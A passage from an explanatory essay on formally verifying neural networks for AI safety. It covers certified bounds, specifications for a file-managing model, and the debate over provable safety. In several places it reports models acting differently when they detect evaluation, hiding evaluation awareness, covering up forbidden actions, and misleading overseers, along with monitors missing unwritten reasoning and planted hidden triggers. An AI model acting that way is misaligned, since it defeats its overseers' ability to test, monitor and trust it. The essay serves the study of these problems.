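`lead > L · ε + limit on rounding error`

The limit covers every image within the permitted range. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. For handwritten digits, the check reduced the share of certified images only from 95.7% to 95.5%. For small photographs, it reduced the share from 46.1% to 18.9%, and extra measurements with 64-bit numbers raised it to 33.0%.

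The method certified nothing with 16-bit numbers, which many language models use. Murray also lists the verifier behind Hadad and colleagues' certified circuits among those that assume exact arithmetic. The only evidence about rounding for Somani's circuit is a measurement in which the exact and computed scores differed by at most about 0.00000001.

Another option is to restrict the network to a coarse set of values so that rounding can eliminate the error, as Jia and Rinard suggest. An extracted program that uses only whole numbers and true-or-false values already avoids the problem, as long as engineers run it instead of the network.

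### The software around the proof

A verifier usually receives an exported copy of a network, and the copy may not behave like the original. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out that exporting can lose parts of a program that did not run during the export. A mistake in how the software pads short inputs, or in which positions attention may use, can also produce a valid proof about the wrong computation. Their system, written for the proof assistant Lean, uses the same definition of the network to run it and to prove things about it. The proof does not cover the fast code for graphics processors.

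The proof checker can have faults too. Openwall (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. A second, independent checker also accepted it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, since patched, that made a bogus proof look as though Lean had checked it. Both proofs relied on unusual faults, so they are a reason to recheck important proofs with corrected software, but not to distrust Lean proofs in general.

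Faults outside the proof may be a more ordinary risk. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified file-compression program. In 105 million runs, the program's own code had no memory errors. The tests found two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover, including one in the software that Lean programs need in order to run.

### Questions to ask about a verified circuit

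- Does the proof cover the original model, a modified model, a circuit or a separate program?
- Which inputs does it cover, and will the model receive others in use?
- Which outputs does it compare, and could the model choose something else?
- Does it set the rest of the model to zero, sample its effects, or limit them on every input?
- Which results did the researchers prove, and which did they estimate from tests? How did they choose the tests?
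- If they checked several parts separately, did they also check them together?
- If they say the model never does something, does the proof cover every path to that behaviour?
- Does the proof allow for the number format, hardware and software that will run the model?
- Which export tools and proof checker does the result depend on, and has anyone checked it independently?

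## Which safety properties could be stated and proved

A proof needs a precise statement, and the safety properties people most want are hard to state precisely. Suppose a company uses a language model to manage its files and wants it never to delete a file without approval, to behave the same whether or not anyone is testing it, to report honestly on what it has done, and to do no harm. A verifier could use the deletion rule almost as written, but the other three depend on terms that nobody has fully defined.

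### Rules about listed inputs

Suppose every request arrives as a form that names one of 200 folders and one of five operations, and records whether a manager has approved it. There are 200 × 5 × 2 = 2,000 possible forms. If D is the set of all these forms and N(r) is the operation the model chooses for form r, the rule is

`for every r in D: if approved(r) = no, then N(r) ≠ delete`

Nothing in this statement needs interpretation, and anyone could check it by running the model on all 2,000 forms.

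The attempt fails when people write requests in their own words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 possible requests of 1,000 tokens, far too many to list. A larger problem is that the form had a box for `approved`, but approval now has to be judged from what people write. "Go ahead once Maria has checked it" is an approval only if Maria has checked it. A specification could use a program that looks for certain phrases, but the proof would then guarantee only that the model obeys those phrases.

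Supporters of formal verification often propose starting with precise rules. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine can check an order against a list of forbidden sequences, but "dangerous sequence" is much harder to define.

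### The absence of an internal pathway

Some models behave better when they recognise a test. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests. Nanda and colleagues recount that when researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity that represented being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. The company with the file manager would like a proof that no pathway for recognising tests affects decisions about its files.

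Suppose researchers have found a feature t that is active when the model detects a test. They could write the property as

`for every r in D, and all values a and b that t can take: N(r | t = a) = N(r | t = b)`

where N(r | t = a) is the model's choice when t is fixed at a. This is precise, and a verifier could check it for a small enough network. But it covers only t. Suppose the model deletes a file whenever this score is positive:

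`score = 2 · urgency + 0 · t − 3 · t′`

Here t′ is another feature that responds to tests. For an urgent request (urgency = 1), the score is 2 in normal use and −1 during a test. The model therefore deletes the file only when it detects no test, even though the property holds for t.

Adding t′ to the property fixes this example, but a real model may contain more copies of the same information. If the prompt itself contains clues that it is a test, nobody can prove that the rest of the model's activity contains no sign of one. Nanda and colleagues describe the subtraction as only a partial remedy in Sonnet 4.5. The company could instead list pairs of requests that differ only in such clues, and require the same decision for both requests in each pair. The guarantee would then cover only the listed clues.

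### Honesty

Olah's example of a worst-case claim was that a model will never lie. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the property has to refer to the model's beliefs as well as its outputs:

`for every r in D and every p in L: if N(r) asserts p, then belief(r, p) > 0`

L is a list of statements such as "the backup is complete". The number `belief(r, p)` is computed from the model's activity and should be positive when the model represents p as true. The company can make "asserts" precise by requiring yes-or-no answers about the statements in L, but it has no similarly simple way to make `belief` precise. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same problem with a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, because checking the rule requires a reliable way to extract beliefs.

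A linear probe could supply a number for a model's belief in a statement, but that number might track whether the statement is true without measuring anything the model acts on. Something similar happened in Lu and colleagues' network for adding 1, where probes read each value accurately, but changing the activity along the same directions often failed to change the output as predicted.

Newer tools translate a model's activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output.

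Descriptions translated from a model's activity are useful evidence for an auditor, but a poor definition of what the model believes. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. If the specification relied on these descriptions, a proof would show only that the model's statements agree with them, and the descriptions could be wrong.

Even with a perfect definition of belief, the model's reports could be false. If a faulty log leads the model to represent an incomplete backup as complete, it can report that the backup is complete without lying.

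### Harmlessness in the world

Deleting a file does harm only through what happens afterwards, for example if a hospital ward needs the file the next morning. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore say that a guarantee needs three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For the file manager, the property might be

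`for every state s: P_W(harm | s, N(s)) ≤ 10^-6`

where P_W is the probability of harm, according to world model W, if the AI takes action N(s) in state s.

Most of the difficulty is in defining W and `harm`, even though this formula looks as precise as the rule about deletion. W would have to represent who uses each file and why. Harm is a vague term, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because people disagree about borderline cases. The company could measure something simpler, such as the number of complaints, but an AI that tries to minimise complaints might make it harder to complain.

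Errors in the world model also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a verifier proves a system safe over n steps in that model, the system is safe in reality with probability at least

`(1 − ε)^n`

For 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.1%, this is about 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about 0.001%. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure instead of bounding it, but an estimate also requires a definition of failure.

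### Whether anything short of proof is enough

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof can protect people from an AI more capable than its testers. Such an AI could manipulate evidence and beliefs, but it could not do what a proof shows to be impossible. They reason that because a computer has a finite number of states, every true statement about what it can do has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

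The argument shows that a proof exists, but not that anyone can write it down. Checking every case is a proof, but this was already impractical for Gross and colleagues' tiny networks once the lists had 20 numbers. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that a system is unsafe. The argument also covers only the states of a computer, while harm to a hospital ward depends on the world outside the computer.

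Tegmark and Omohundro propose building systems for which proofs are practical. They want hardware that runs only programs with a valid proof, and people to keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, goes further and proposes a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) without quantitative safety bounds, comparable to the rules for selling drugs. As evidence that proofs are possible, the speaker describes extracting an addition program from a black box and proving that it works for "any numbers whatsoever", but the addition proof that Michaud and colleagues published covers only ten-bit numbers.

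The plan also relies on AI to turn neural networks into code. A model might write down its own knowledge as a program, but Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AGI could do this fully, by which point it might be too late. They therefore propose that a second AI could instead extract the algorithms from the first model's weights. MIPS did this automatically for about half of its small tasks, but nobody has done it for a whole language model.

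### Guarantees without reading the network

The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose holds if the verifier can show that the AI or its outputs meet the specification, even if nobody has extracted readable code from the network or understands it. The verifier could check each proposed action separately and block any that it cannot prove safe.

The main argument against relying on tests is that they miss failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

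This approach moves much of the difficulty from the network to the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be hard to get data about starting conditions that is accurate enough to prove strong guarantees. The speaker in another FAR.AI talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that one group of proposals requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

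Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee without making it false. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. Finally, they argue that every other approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

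Stating assumptions openly is an advantage, though it does not make them true. The argument from capable AI is weaker, because an AI can carry out a plan if it understands what the plan depends on, while a proof of harmlessness must also cover side effects.

Human behaviour is especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI's actions to be safe under all of them. A larger set is more likely to include what people actually do, but it leaves fewer actions that the verifier can approve. For example, if the set includes always doing the opposite of what a chatbot advises, the verifier can approve almost no advice.

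In the comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro replied that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verified. Another commenter, who also supports software that carries its own proofs, still called the proposals Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic".

### Bounded claims for debugging

Somani proposes proving narrow properties of a large model, because no foreseeable technique could prove that it will never do harm on any input, even if someone managed to define harm. Somani compares this to debugging a web browser. Engineers can prove that one routine uses memory safely, or that a patch fixes a fault without causing another, even though they can't prove that the browser will never crash. For a language model, they might prove that a circuit cannot activate a forbidden feature on any input in a declared domain.

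Such claims are precise enough to prove, and when one is false, a counterexample can help engineers find the fault. If the file manager mishandled one type of form, they could fix the mechanism responsible and check that every other decision on the 2,000 forms stayed the same.

However, the most serious faults may occur on inputs outside the domain. The comparison with a browser is also imperfect. A proof of memory safety normally covers every input a routine can receive, and the rest of the browser has to call the routine to use it. But a transformer can bypass a circuit, as Somani's own model usually could.

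### What the laboratories now expect

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from complete reverse engineering. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in December 2025 that "grand goals like near-complete reverse-engineering still feel far out of reach", though they could not rule out success with more time and investment.

They wrote that perfect reconstruction by sparse autoencoders "would be fantastic, but seems highly unrealistic", and that they did not know what anyone could conclude if the error were smaller but not zero. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he did not expect researchers to understand models well enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want" (quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*).

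Lindsey describes the Anthropic team's long-term agenda as "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", and says that its priorities "have shifted substantially" over the past year. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only text may miss more. The team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Interpretability can help with this work without proofs, because even an imperfect monitor can catch some bad behaviour.

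Other researchers still want to understand networks fully. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that this goal is far from dead, and cites progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements in the design of image networks made 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, and thinks most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters.

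Related work by Goodfire suggests that much of a network's activity may be unimportant. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. A description of the remaining 8% could be much shorter, but the loss is an average, and a proof would have to bound the effect of the removed activations on every input in the domain.

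### When proofs become cheap

In the comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro also expected AI to match a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for safety and other applications. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a collection of MetaMath theorems in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022.

Such systems start from a statement that someone else has written. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits on one line:

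`for all whole numbers a, b, c > 0 and n > 2: a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Mathematicians agreed on what this statement meant long before anyone could prove it. For the file manager, only the rule about deletion is as clear, and only when it is restricted to the 2,000 forms. We could not settle what counts as harm or belief by building a better prover.

AI has probably made specifications easier to draft, but not to confirm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose and criticise specifications, and to find cases where two candidates give different results. For example, two specifications might differ on whether overwriting a file with blanks counts as deleting it. A person has to decide which is right, and no program can check that decision in the way that Lean checks a proof.

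Faithfulness is more promising, because a claim that a program P stays close to a network N can be purely mathematical:

`for every x in D: |N(x) − P(x)| ≤ ε`

An AI prover could attempt this for any network and program, but no proof exists if the statement is false, as it was for Somani's circuit, which was right on 511 of 512 prompts. The statement may also be true but have no short proof, which Gross and colleagues suspect is common in large networks. Although proofs now take less effort to produce, in 2026 Huang and colleagues still checked their decompiled transformers by measuring agreement on samples, as did Hayes and colleagues with their programs for attention heads.

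Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has limits in principle, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. The NP-completeness result, like Adolfi and colleagues' results on circuit discovery, concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out proofs about systems designed to be easy to verify.

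### Writing verified software directly

If AI can write a program and its proof together, engineers may not need to extract the program from a network. Tegmark and Omohundro also support this approach. People have already written verified software by hand, including seL4, the core of an operating system, but Tegmark and Omohundro say this took "gargantuan effort". Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of using AI to translate programs from C into Rust. The original program supplies most of the specification, because the translation has to do the same thing.

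Writing the software directly removes the problem of faithfulness, since the program does not have to match a network, but the specification remains a problem. For example, nobody has a complete specification of a good translation. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that neural networks translate text and hold conversations better than any program people know how to write. When a specification is precise, AI can often write the program from it, so extraction adds little. Extraction is more useful when a network has found an algorithm that people do not know, or when people need to understand a model already in use.

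The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports AI-written verified software but calls it "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". One objection is that using it in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Verified software does not have to replace the model, however. It can also limit what an unverified model is able to do. The company could send all of the file manager's commands through this function:

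```python
def handle(operation, file, approved):
    if operation == "delete" and not approved:
        return "refused"
    return execute(operation, file)
```

If the model has no other access to the files and only a manager can set `approved`, the model cannot use the delete operation without approval, whatever text it receives. The proof does not involve the network. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly point out that engineers can state that a self-driving car must not hit anything, even if they cannot specify what its image-recognition network should do with every possible scene.

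The function blocks only the operation it names, so the model could still destroy a file by overwriting it with blanks until someone adds a rule against that. The model could also mislead the manager into approving a deletion, which the function cannot detect.
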